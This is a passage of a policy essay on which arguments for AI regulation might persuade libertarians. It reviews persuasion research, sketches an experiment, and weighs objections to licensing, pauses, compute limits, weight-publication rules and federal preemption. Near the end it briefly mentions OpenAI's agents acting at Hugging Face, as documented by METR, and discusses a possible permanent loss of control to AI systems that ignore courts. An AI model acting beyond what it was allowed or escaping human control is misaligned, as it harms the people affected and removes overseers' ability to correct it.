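Musk supported California's SB 1047 in 2024 even though, as *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California’s AI bill* (2024) noted, it would have applied to his own company, xAI. But it would also have applied to OpenAI, the larger rival he was suing. The 2023 pause letter raises a similar doubt about his motives, since he had incorporated xAI about two weeks before it appeared. He had been warning about AI for years before he owned a competitor to OpenAI, so his fear is probably real, but a suspicious listener can still easily reply that he wanted to slow a rival.

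Yudkowsky and Soares have no AI company to protect, but their calls for restrictions surprise nobody because they have built their careers on warning about the danger of AI. A libertarian will see them as committed campaigners, whatever their views on taxes or drug laws. Tallinn has the same reputation, and he was also an early investor in Anthropic.

Buterin is more useful because he criticised SB 1047 while rejecting the most popular argument against it, which someone just taking a side would have had no reason to do. His solutions do tend to involve cryptography, which is his professional interest. Mowshowitz's campaign against the Jones Act may help him persuade people who know about it, though most of his readers come for his writing on AI.

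Ball is the closest match to the Republican in the climate experiment. He opposed the best-known safety bill, worked for an administration that rejects safety mandates, and doubts that AI will kill everyone. An advocate would do best to quote his 2024 argument for transparency, which he made before he joined OpenAI.

The endorsements from Musk, Buterin and Tallinn aren't independent, because all three have ties to the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn co-founded it, Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. A listener who learns this may count the three endorsements as one.

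Whether any of these figures changes libertarians' minds is unknown. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which libertarians read the same argument for an AI rule attributed to Ball, to Musk or to no one.

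## What experiments and surveys show about persuading free-market audiences

Political persuasion researchers usually sort Americans into Democrats, Republicans and independents, and a libertarian could be in any of those groups. Suppose one Republican in ten is a libertarian, and an argument about AI surveillance raises support for a rule by 20 percentage points among those libertarians but not at all among other Republicans. A survey that records only party would show a two-point rise among Republicans, which is easy to mistake for chance. Asking people to place themselves between "liberal" and "conservative" doesn't identify libertarians either, because someone who wants lower taxes and legal drugs has no obvious place on that scale.

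### Who libertarians are

*Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) used data from YourMorals.org, a website where volunteers fill in questionnaires about morality and personality. Participants could identify themselves as libertarians, an option that major surveys such as Gallup's did not offer. Between June 2007 and January 2011, 157,804 people raised in the United States took part, and 11,994 of them (7.6%) chose that label. Most people answered only one or two questionnaires, so some comparisons rest on far fewer libertarians, such as 525 for the questions about liberty.

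These are some of the average scores. Each row has its own scale, and a higher number means more of the trait.

| | Libertarians | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value placed on economic liberty | 4.27 | 2.32 | 3.88 |
| Value placed on freedom of lifestyle | 4.47 | 3.89 | 3.51 |
| Moral weight given to harm | 2.73 | 3.68 | 3.03 |
| Sympathy for people in trouble | 3.21 | 3.92 | 3.57 |
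| Resistance to restrictions and advice | 3.40 | 3.15 | 3.01 |
| Logic puzzles solved, out of three | 2.06 | 1.73 | 1.57 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average libertarian values economic liberty more than 99% of liberals and about 70% of conservatives do. Libertarians and conservatives are therefore fairly close on economics. They are much further apart on tradition, loyalty and authority, which libertarians care about as little as liberals do. An appeal to patriotism or respect for institutions that persuades a conservative may have no effect on a libertarian.

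Iyer and colleagues found that libertarians give harm less moral weight and feel less sympathy than other people, so a speech about victims' suffering may move them less. Libertarians also enjoy hard thinking slightly more than liberals and moderately more than conservatives. Psychologists have found that people who score high on this trait pay more attention to arguments and less to how attractive or credible the speaker is. A well-made argument may therefore matter more with libertarians than an admired speaker, although Iyer and colleagues didn't test any messages.

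The participants were volunteers who had gone looking for a morality quiz, so the 7.6% is not a reliable estimate of how many Americans are libertarians. Four-fifths of the libertarians were men, compared with half of the liberals, which explains some of the differences between them. The gap on the logic puzzles, for example, shrinks by about half when men are compared with men and women with women. The data are also from the years of Ron Paul's presidential campaigns and the Tea Party, so technology-industry libertarians in 2026 may be quite different.

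### Doubting a problem because of its solution

Solution aversion is the tendency to doubt that a problem exists when its proposed remedy is unwelcome. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) described four studies of it, three of them experiments. In the best known, Republicans and Democrats read that worldwide temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit during the 21st century. Some then read about a regulatory response, such as a carbon tax, and others about a free-market one, such as new green technology.

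Republicans' expectations about warming depended on the proposed remedy, even though the remedy has no logical bearing on how much the planet will warm. When the remedy was the free market, 55% of Republicans expected temperatures to rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with only 22% when it was regulation. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

Press accounts give two sets of figures for this experiment. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) reports the 22% and 55% as measures of belief in the stated temperature rise. *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning* (2014), a blog post, quotes the same figures from the paper itself, where Campbell and Kay call them agreement with the climate science. In a Bangor Daily News column, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead gave 17% and 64% as the shares of Republicans who agreed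 with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose statement combined the temperature forecast with the claim that humans are responsible. The 22% and 55% are safer to quote because Sunstein didn't name the survey question behind his numbers.

Either gap is large, but the experiment was small. Duke University reported 120 to 188 participants in each of the three experiments, although Sunstein wrote that a large number of people took part. Even if this experiment had 188 participants, split evenly between two parties and two remedies, only 47 Republicans would have read each version. With groups of that size, the true difference could plausibly be from about 15 to 52 points.

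The two versions differed in more than how much government they called for. By Sunstein's account, one recommended restrictions and the other recommended that America profit from green technology, so Republicans may have been reacting to the expected cost. Some may also have become suspicious of a scientific claim because it came with a political demand, which is not unreasonable.

The air-pollution experiment is more relevant to libertarians because it measured free-market beliefs directly. All the participants were Republicans, and those with the strongest free-market beliefs were especially likely to accept the American Lung Association's warnings when the proposed response suited those beliefs. In the remaining experiment, supporters of gun control took violent home break-ins more seriously when they read that gun control would reduce them than when they read that it would make them worse.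 Advocates of AI rules presumably have the same bias, and someone who already likes regulation may believe in a danger too readily because it justifies more regulation.

The climate experiment has no well-known large replication, which is a reason for caution. When researchers repeat published social science studies, roughly half of the findings hold up, and the effects are usually much smaller. Related work is consistent with the experiment, though. Graham Dixon, who co-wrote a later study of climate opinion, told an interviewer for the Niskanen Center that communicators have to address free-market beliefs because they are a main cause of conservative scepticism.

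Outside a laboratory, people also hear opposing arguments. McCright, Charters and colleagues (2015) warned that earlier studies may have overestimated how much the presentation of climate change influences people, because they ignored organised denial in the media. The journalist Chris Mooney, quoted in Physics Today's *Journalists examine the “solution aversion” response to climate science* (2014), doubted that praising green technology as a free-market solution would make the issue less polarised.

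Dean Ball complains that his fellow libertarians deny catastrophic risks because they fear what the state would do about them, in effect accusing them of solution aversion. If he is right, an advocate who opens by proposing a federal licence for AI models may make listeners doubt the danger itself. Discussing the danger alongside a remedy they can accept, such as liability, might avoid this, but it would be honest only if the advocate would really be satisfied with that remedy.

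### Following the party

Another explanation is that people take their opinions from their party. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who later lost a primary after calling for action on climate change, dismissed the issue for six years without looking into the science. "All I knew was that Al Gore was for it," he recalled.

Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, tested whether people's support for a climate policy depends on which party proposes it. In 2014, each member of a national panel of 1,056 people read about one of two policies. One was cap-and-trade, which Democrats had championed and which limits total carbon emissions and lets companies trade permits. The other was a carbon tax whose revenue pays for cuts in other taxes, an idea some prominent conservatives favour. The researchers told participants, at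 random, either that House Democrats had proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it, or the reverse. Participants rated their support from −3 to 3 and said whether they would email their representative to support the policy.

| | Own party proposed it | Other party proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' average support | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| Republicans' average support | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| Democrats who would send an email | 43% | 30% |
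| Republicans who would send an email | 30% | 22% |

The content of the policy mattered less. Average support for the carbon tax was only a third of a point higher than for cap-and-trade, and Republicans did not prefer the tax by any more than Democrats did. This is some evidence against trying to win over Republicans with a market-friendly design, though Republicans with strong free-market beliefs might have disliked both policies, since Campbell and Kay had counted a carbon tax as regulation. The experiment shows that party matters a good deal, but it doesn't rule out an effect of ideology.

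People also expected more partisanship than there was. They guessed that Republicans would rate a Democratic proposal at −0.82 on average, but the actual average was close to neutral. A Republican who privately likes a Democratic idea may keep quiet because he thinks other Republicans dislike it. If the same is true of AI rules, telling Republicans how many other Republicans accept a rule might build as much support as another argument for it.

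Campbell told VICE News that solution aversion is "about ideology not about party membership". The two explanations therefore predict different reactions to the same AI proposals:

| Proposal | If unwelcome remedies cause doubt | If people follow their party |
|---|---|---|
| A Republican proposes a federal licence for AI models | Free-market listeners doubt the danger | Republicans support the licence |
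| A Democrat proposes that developers pay for harm they cause | Free-market listeners accept the danger more readily | Republicans oppose the proposal |

Both could be true, since Campbell and Kay measured belief in a problem while Van Boven and colleagues measured support for a policy. They could also apply to different people. A loyal Republican may follow Trump on AI, but a libertarian who votes for neither party has no reason to. He might still follow Reason magazine or the Cato Institute, but neither experiment tested this.

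### Surveys and experiments about AI

Surveys from 2022 and 2023 are dated because they predate the first state laws on frontier AI and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, but one bears directly on solution aversion. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share of Republican officials who thought government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%, while the share of Democrats rose from 75% to 84%.

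The two parties mostly agreed about what AI would do but disagreed about which policies to adopt. If solution aversion had been strong, the Republicans who disliked regulation should also have expected less harm. Perhaps they didn't because few people had yet linked the danger to a particular remedy. If so, the agreement may not last. Advocates could also use the argument about state power with these officials, since 83% of them expected AI to increase surveillance.

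In a nationally representative 2023 survey analysed in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), people who trusted the government more were more likely to support regulating AI, including slowing it down or banning some of it, while people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. This suggests a problem with the argument about regulatory capture, because telling a libertarian that AI companies manipulate the law may reduce his trust in the companies but probably also reduces his trust in whatever agency would regulate them.

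There is less recent evidence on American ideology. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed European opinion and found that support for AI laws depended largely on whether people thought the European Union's existing efforts were adequate. Ideology mattered more among people who saw AI mainly as a risk, while opinions of the policy itself mattered more among those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Technology-industry libertarians see AI mainly as an opportunity, so they might respond better to an argument about a specific gap in existing law than to a general warning. But Europeans live under different laws, and the analysis can't show that changing someone's view of existing law would change their support for a new one.

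NBC's November 2026 exit poll is current, but it covered whether voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, not whether they wanted rules for it.

A randomised experiment shows that reading about AI can change what Americans think of it, at least briefly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the United States, collected between January and May. Most participants read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described the systems in human terms ("how they think") and some of which did not. The wording made little or no difference to their views. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons, and their views shifted substantially.

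The researchers' questions included who was responsible when AI caused harm, whether people might lose control of it and whether safety testing works. They asked immediately after the reading, so the effect may have faded within days. They were also studying language rather than persuasion, and the warnings they used resemble the extinction arguments that many libertarians already reject.

If anyone has run a randomised test of the liability, surveillance or capture arguments on self-identified libertarians, the results aren't widely known. Campaigns often test messages privately, so Leading the Future or Public First may have better evidence than anyone has published. For now, an advocate's choice among these arguments depends mostly on which are sound and which fit what libertarians say they believe.

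### Belief, support and action

An argument can change people's beliefs about a danger without changing what they want done about it or what they do themselves. In the 2014 climate survey, 70% of Republicans believed in climate change, but on average they were neutral about a Democratic plan to address it, and only 22% said they would email Congress to support the plan. Sending an email takes more effort than telling a researcher you would, so the share who would actually have sent one was probably lower.

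Belief in climate change still matters. In a second article, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) report that each extra point of belief among Republicans went with about 0.7 of a point more support for the policy, on scales of the same length. They accept that solution aversion could explain this, since people who dislike a policy may persuade themselves that the problem isn't real. Belief doesn't guarantee action among liberals either. In a review of experiments on climate opinion, Rode and Ditto (2021) observe that many liberals lack the motivation or urgency to do much about climate change.

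Persuading libertarians to stop opposing an AI rule could help even if they never support it. Few libertarians will ever campaign for a federal statute, but some write the articles and testimony that other people use to oppose one. If a message led active opponents of an incident-reporting law to stop fighting it, a survey question about support might miss the change because they would still dislike the law.

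### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test which argument works by recruiting self-described libertarians and confirming the label with Iyer and colleagues' questions about economic and lifestyle liberty. They would randomly assign each person to read one of five texts of equal length: the argument from rights against imposed risk, the argument about losses larger than a company can pay, the surveillance argument, the capture argument, or an unrelated article. Each argument should have several versions, so that one badly written version doesn't make a good argument look weak.

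Each person would also read about one proposed rule, either a duty to report incidents or a federal licence, and learn that either a Republican or a Democrat had proposed it. If the licence makes people doubt the danger, that is solution aversion. If their support depends on the proposer's party, they are following a party. Both rules should concern safety alone, because mentioning bias could muddle the results. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of German and American opinion, predicted that Republicans would accept moderating AI's output for safety more readily than for reducing bias.

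Everyone should then read a good free-market reply, because they would hear one in real life. The researchers would record three outcomes:

- Belief: how likely the person thinks it is that AI will contribute to a disaster killing more than 50 people within ten years.
- Support: whether he would vote for the proposed rule, and separately whether he would vote for limits on the government's own use of AI.
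- Action: whether he actually sends a message to his representative, for or against.

The separate question about limits on government would show whether the surveillance argument increases support for a rule on developers. The researchers should ask about belief and support again a month later.

The number of people needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. If *p* is the share who support the rule and *δ* is the difference between two groups, each group needs about

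*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / δ²*

Using 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The table is based on the assumptions that about half of the participants support the rule and that 7.6% of people call themselves libertarians, as on YourMorals.org.

| Difference to detect | Libertarians per text | Libertarians in all | People to screen |
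|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 392 | 1,960 | 26,000 |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 7,840 | 103,000 |
| 3 points | 4,356 | 21,780 | 287,000 |

A five-point difference seems a sensible target, since a single text rarely changes many minds on a political question. Surveying participants a few weeks beforehand would roughly halve the number needed if their earlier and later answers are closely related (a correlation of about 0.7). The experiment would then need about 4,000 libertarians, found by screening about 53,000 people, plus extra to replace those who drop out before the final survey. Varying the rule and the proposer would not require more participants, because each comparison uses everyone. But testing whether a particular argument suits a particular rule would require several times as many.

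Including a second group, made up of Republicans who don't call themselves libertarians, would show whether the two audiences differ, and these people would be much easier to find. Payments for the libertarian sample would total about $33,000, at $5 for each of the 4,000 libertarians and 25 cents for each screening question.

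## Rules that libertarians continue to reject: licences, pauses and controls on computing

Libertarians would probably reject some AI rules however well an advocate worded the case for them, because the rules conflict with libertarian commitments unrelated to AI. Such rules include government approval before release, a pause or ban on superintelligence, limits on computing power and restrictions on publishing models.

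One bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, contains some form of all four. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would then need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

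The bill had no real chance in a Republican Congress, and it will lapse in January unless it passes. But Democrats will control the next Congress, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that Casar hopes to win Republican votes in that Congress for a "skinny bill" against AI that improves itself.

### Government approval before release

Thierer objects that an approval requirement reverses the presumption of innocence. He told a House subcommittee that European-style regulation in effect treats entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent" of some theoretical future crime. He would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop an invention, as a criminal court puts it on the prosecutor.

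The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By that ratio, a court should convict only if the chance of guilt is above ten in eleven, or 91%. The same reasoning works for products. If *B* is the cost of blocking something safe and *R* is the cost of releasing something dangerous, blocking is the better choice when the chance of danger, *p*, is high enough that

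*p > B / (B + R)*

Suppose blocking a safe model would cost the public $20 billion. If releasing a dangerous one would cost $2 billion, an official should block a model only when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 91%, the same threshold that Blackstone's ratio implies. If releasing a dangerous one would cost $5 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.4%. The presumption of innocence therefore suits ordinary products much better than potentially catastrophic ones. Thierer partly accepts this, since he allows more precaution against catastrophic and irreversible harms, but he would still want evidence that the chance is above 0.4%.

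The history of drug regulation supports both sides. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, an examiner at the Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. A new drug could then go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected to its safety data, and Kelsey kept objecting. Congress responded to the scandal in 1962 by ending automatic approval and requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked, although Kelsey had already stopped thalidomide under the earlier, more modest rules. Sam Peltzman later estimated that the 1962 law cut the number of new drugs by more than half.

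The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, starts with a fairly modest check. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and, on request, hand over the code, the training data or the model itself. Developers who released a model without doing so would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so it doesn't quite create a licence. But the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, possibly including licensing, and propose options for controlling superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation.

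Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, drafted a 2026 bill with a similar programme. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market research group, objected that established developers might cope with the bill while start-ups struggled and American products fell behind foreign ones.

A voluntary version already exists. In June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A libertarian who accepts that order objects to letting an official decide what happens after a bad result, not to testing itself. Companies may take too much risk because their owners' losses are limited, and officials may block too much because voters rarely notice a delay. Better tests don't remove either bias, so this disagreement is likely to last.

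### A pause or a ban on superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary of their bill, describes a ban on any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Their later announcement, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, limits the ban to systems that exceed human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

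The narrower wording doesn't solve the problem, because the bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a "precursor characteristic", one that "could lead to" superintelligence. As Reason points out, the first characteristic on the list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors say that today's models can already automate that research. By their own account, then, the bill would ban models that people are using now. The criminal penalties also apply to people who break the law recklessly rather than intentionally.

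Libertarians would object even to a perfectly drafted pause, on the grounds that emergency powers outlast emergencies. The economic historian Robert Higgs made this case in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In a war or a depression, people demand action and government takes on new powers. Afterwards it gives up some of them, but seldom all, because officials and beneficiaries defend the rest, judges have approved them and the public has got used to them. Government therefore enters the next crisis with more power than it had before the last one. Higgs calls this the ratchet effect.

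Congress made employers withhold income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War, and employers still withhold it. In 1933, Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks under a 1917 law against trading with wartime enemies. The Defense Production Act, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026, dates from the Korean War.

Higgs's thesis describes a tendency with large exceptions. Congress let wartime rationing and most price controls end soon after 1945, and federal spending fell from over 40% of national output in 1944 to about 11% in 1948, not far above its prewar level. But the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill has no end date. It would last until the new department was ready to replace it with permanent supervision, so the government would keep the power it had taken.

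An advocate could offer a pause that expires after, say, two years unless Congress renews it, and some classical liberals might consider that. But it wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt anyone will know how to control superintelligence in two years. They see an emergency with no foreseeable end, which is the kind Higgs's readers fear most.

R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), by Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, cites a projection of the investment a pause would interrupt: $10.3 trillion in AI between 2025 and 2032, or about $1.3 trillion a year. If a one-year pause wasted a tenth of one year's investment, or $130 billion, it would have to lower the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by 2.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the danger is extinction, and each life is valued at $10 million as before,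 lowering the chance by two in a million would be enough. Someone who believes AI could cause extinction will therefore find almost any pause worthwhile, while someone worried only about cyberattacks has good reason to ask how a pause would prevent one.

Other countries might not pause. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, expects China to ignore such rules and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek to keep improving their models, which would leave Americans with weaker defences. The sponsors want international agreements and export controls to prevent this. But the more effective those agreements are, the closer they come to the worldwide enforcer that Peter Thiel warned about.

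Libertarians aren't the only people who think the bill goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) says the country needs an AI agency and may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, but he opposes a permanent ban that binds only Americans. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their views are evidence about the danger, but a free-market listener will notice that engineers have no special knowledge of how cabinet departments behave.

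### Limits on owning and using computing power

Most libertarians regard a computer as property like any other. In their view, its owner may use it as she likes unless she invades someone else's person or property, and running calculations does neither. People also use computers to write, publish and organise, so some libertarians compare limiting computing to limiting the ownership of printing presses.

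Montana turned this view into law in 2025. Under its Right to Compute Act, state and local governments may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and governments usually fail it. Thierer has suggested that other states consider laws like Montana's.

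The right-to-compute law still allows restrictions that serve compelling interests, which include stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres. It also requires anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy. An advocate can point out that even a right-to-compute law treats an AI system running a power station differently from one writing poems. However, the law cannot block federal restrictions, since federal statutes override state ones.

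The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies use, manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. One chip would need about 800 years to reach the threshold, so the pause would not affect hobbyists. A thousand chips would need about ten months and, at $2 an hour each, would cost around $14 million to rent. Plenty of companies and some universities could afford that. The rule would therefore cover many organisations that nobody considers dangerous, although supporters describe it as a limit on a few giants.

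Supporters of computing limits focus on hardware because it is the easiest thing for officials to count if they want to find dangerous projects before they are finished. Anyone can copy software easily, but only a few factories make advanced chips, and a data centre large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide. Libertarians who would let a man stop his neighbour from stockpiling dynamite already accept that some property is too dangerous to leave unrestricted.

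Unlike dynamite, which can explode by itself, a warehouse of chips is harmless until somebody trains or runs a dangerous model on it, and people might use the same chips to forecast the weather. Limiting chips is more like limiting steel because people make guns from it. People still disagree about whether scale alone is evidence of danger. Scale becomes weaker evidence as training gets cheaper, and lowering the compute threshold to keep up would affect far more people.

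The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a cruder proposal that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a law to keep harmful AI products off the market. The ban would apply even to a centre meant only for scheduling hospital operations.

Data centres are also unpopular for other reasons. By a count Landes cites, voters passed about 33 restrictive measures out of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026. They were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services, so the votes are poor evidence that the public wants limits on AI research. A libertarian can side with the neighbours on noise, which is an ordinary nuisance claim, without accepting any limit on what the chips compute.

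### Restrictions on publishing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and retrain it, even to remove its safeguards. If the Sanders-Casar bill bans possession of a model that can hack, a student who downloaded one before the law passed could be breaking it by keeping the file.

Libertarians often argue that publishing software is speech. In the 1990s, the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, that he needed a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, because the First Amendment almost never allows the government to make people get permission before they speak. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in the meantime. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals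 court held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas.

It is uncertain whether this covers weights, because nobody can read 500 billion numbers and learn what the author thinks, as a programmer can with source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court agreed that a program for copying DVDs was speech, but let a judge forbid a website to post it because of what the program did when run. A government lawyer would make the same argument about a model that designs pathogens. The publisher could answer that researchers do learn from weights by studying how a model works inside. That is true, but such research is only a small part of what people do with weights.

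A follower of Rothbard wouldn't wait for the courts, since copying a file violates no one's person or property. Classical liberals care more about the consequences, and open weights benefit people who fear concentrated power because no company or official can switch them off. Raus opposes a ban on open-source models and wants businesses and individuals to have the latest tools to defend against attacks such as the one on Hugging Face.

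The best argument for restricting the release of model weights is that publication is permanent. If OpenAI discovers that a model on its own servers can help someone make a pathogen, it can withdraw the model within hours, but a company that has published the weights can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

How much a restriction achieves depends on what developers elsewhere publish. If a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model six months later, the American law has delayed access to those capabilities by six months. That delay could help a lot against hacking, because software makers can use it to repair flaws that the model finds. It helps less against pathogens, because nobody can fix the human immune system in that time. A narrow rule might therefore require developers to test whether a model helps with biological weapons before they publish it, and restrict nothing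 else. Some classical liberals could probably accept that, but people who regard model weights as speech would still call it a licence to publish.

### One national market or fifty governments

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, divides libertarians. They favor both free trade across state lines and a weak central government, and on this issue they may have to choose between the two.

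Thierer argues for a single national market. The Constitution gave Congress power over interstate commerce partly to stop states from putting up barriers against each other. In September 2025, he counted more than 1,000 AI bills around the country, which defined basic terms differently. A developer can't sensibly train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state ends up setting the rules for everyone. He wants Congress to override all state rules on frontier models and leave states to punish harmful uses of AI under their general laws.

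Libertarians who favour decentralised power reply that people and companies can leave a badly governed state, which gives its politicians a reason to govern well. A bad national law is much harder to escape. Thierer can answer that moving from California to Texas doesn't free a developer from California's rules if it still wants customers there. But a Congress that can cancel state laws can also replace them with something worse. Many who asked for a single national rule in 2025 assumed that Republicans would write it. In 2027, Democratic committee chairs will draft the bills, and a federal licence would apply in Montana as well as in California.

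The fight has been going on since May 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. In the Senate, Blackburn and the Texas Republican Ted Cruz agreed on a shorter version, which Thierer welcomed on 30 June. Blackburn then abandoned it, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the count suggests, because Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost. Rand Paul, the senator libertarians most often claim as their own, also voted for removal.

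Republican leaders tried again that autumn by seeking to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but failed. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that WCBM, a Baltimore radio station, describes as an attempt to preempt state AI regulation, with a role for the Justice Department. A president can challenge a state law in court, but needs an act of Congress to override it.

A single national definition would end the inconsistency Thierer complains about, but it might not be a good one. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, defines artificial intelligence to include any system that learns from experience and improves when exposed to data, which covers even an email spam filter.

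In the same testimony, Thierer said that Congress could consider "light-touch" federal rules alongside preemption, and gave transparency requirements and tailored liability rules as examples. Although he opposes new mandates, he might therefore accept a federal disclosure law in exchange for relief from state laws. A libertarian who trusts the federal government less than California's would refuse that trade.

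### When nobody is left to compensate

Most of the rules libertarians prefer work after the fact, so they need a living victim or heir, a defendant with money and a working court. Extinction would leave none of these, and a permanent loss of control to AI systems that ignored courts would make these rules useless. If such a disaster is possible, only measures taken beforehand can prevent it.

This is the hardest case for a libertarian, and there are three common answers. Many deny that the disaster is likely. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) argues that AI executives talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. It describes today's systems as narrow tools without desires or a drive for self-preservation, and says that anything else is decades away. Executives may well exaggerate, but their motive doesn't show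 whether the danger is real, and METR, which sells no AI models, documented what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Hanson's argument that progress will be gradual is a much better reason for doubt. Since this answer is a forecast rather than a principle, someone who gives it should be able to say what evidence would change his mind.

Others, such as Dean Ball, accept a narrow power to act in advance. The common law that libertarians admire already contains such a power. English judges have long granted injunctions against harm that hasn't happened yet, if the plaintiff can show that the harm is imminent and would be very serious. In *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), a paper manufacturer tried to stop a chemical company from heaping waste beside the river he drew his water from. The judge refused because the danger wasn't imminent and chemists might learn to make the waste harmless, but he left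 the manufacturer free to sue again if the danger grew.

A similar power over AI would let officials ask a judge to stop a particular model, using test results as evidence, and the developer could respond. It would require no licence or new department. A libertarian who lets a man knock the revolver from his neighbour's hand should find it hard to reject. Its weakness is that the danger must be imminent. The waste heap beside the river would have leaked slowly, leaving time for a second lawsuit. If an AI system could become uncontrollable within days, waiting until the danger was imminent might be too late, but acting sooner would mean relying on a forecast.

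The remaining objection accepts the danger but holds that the proposed rules would be worse. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* says that advanced AI could pose serious threats to freedom and security, but it worries more about a cabinet department that decides which systems may exist, because whichever party held power would control it. Its comparisons with the Postal Service and Amtrak, which lose money, are weak, as the article partly admits. The worry about political control is stronger after a year in which the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its contract terms.

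Tyranny might also be irreversible if a government no longer needed soldiers who could refuse its orders. Libertarians who give this answer can therefore use the reasoning from the hardest case against the controls themselves, since nobody could sue a permanent dictatorship either. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction should support a rule that raises the chance of tyranny by two percentage points only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one. Nobody can measure either change, and people who agree about everything else may still disagree about whether an emergency power over AI would do more to prevent a catastrophe or to cause one.
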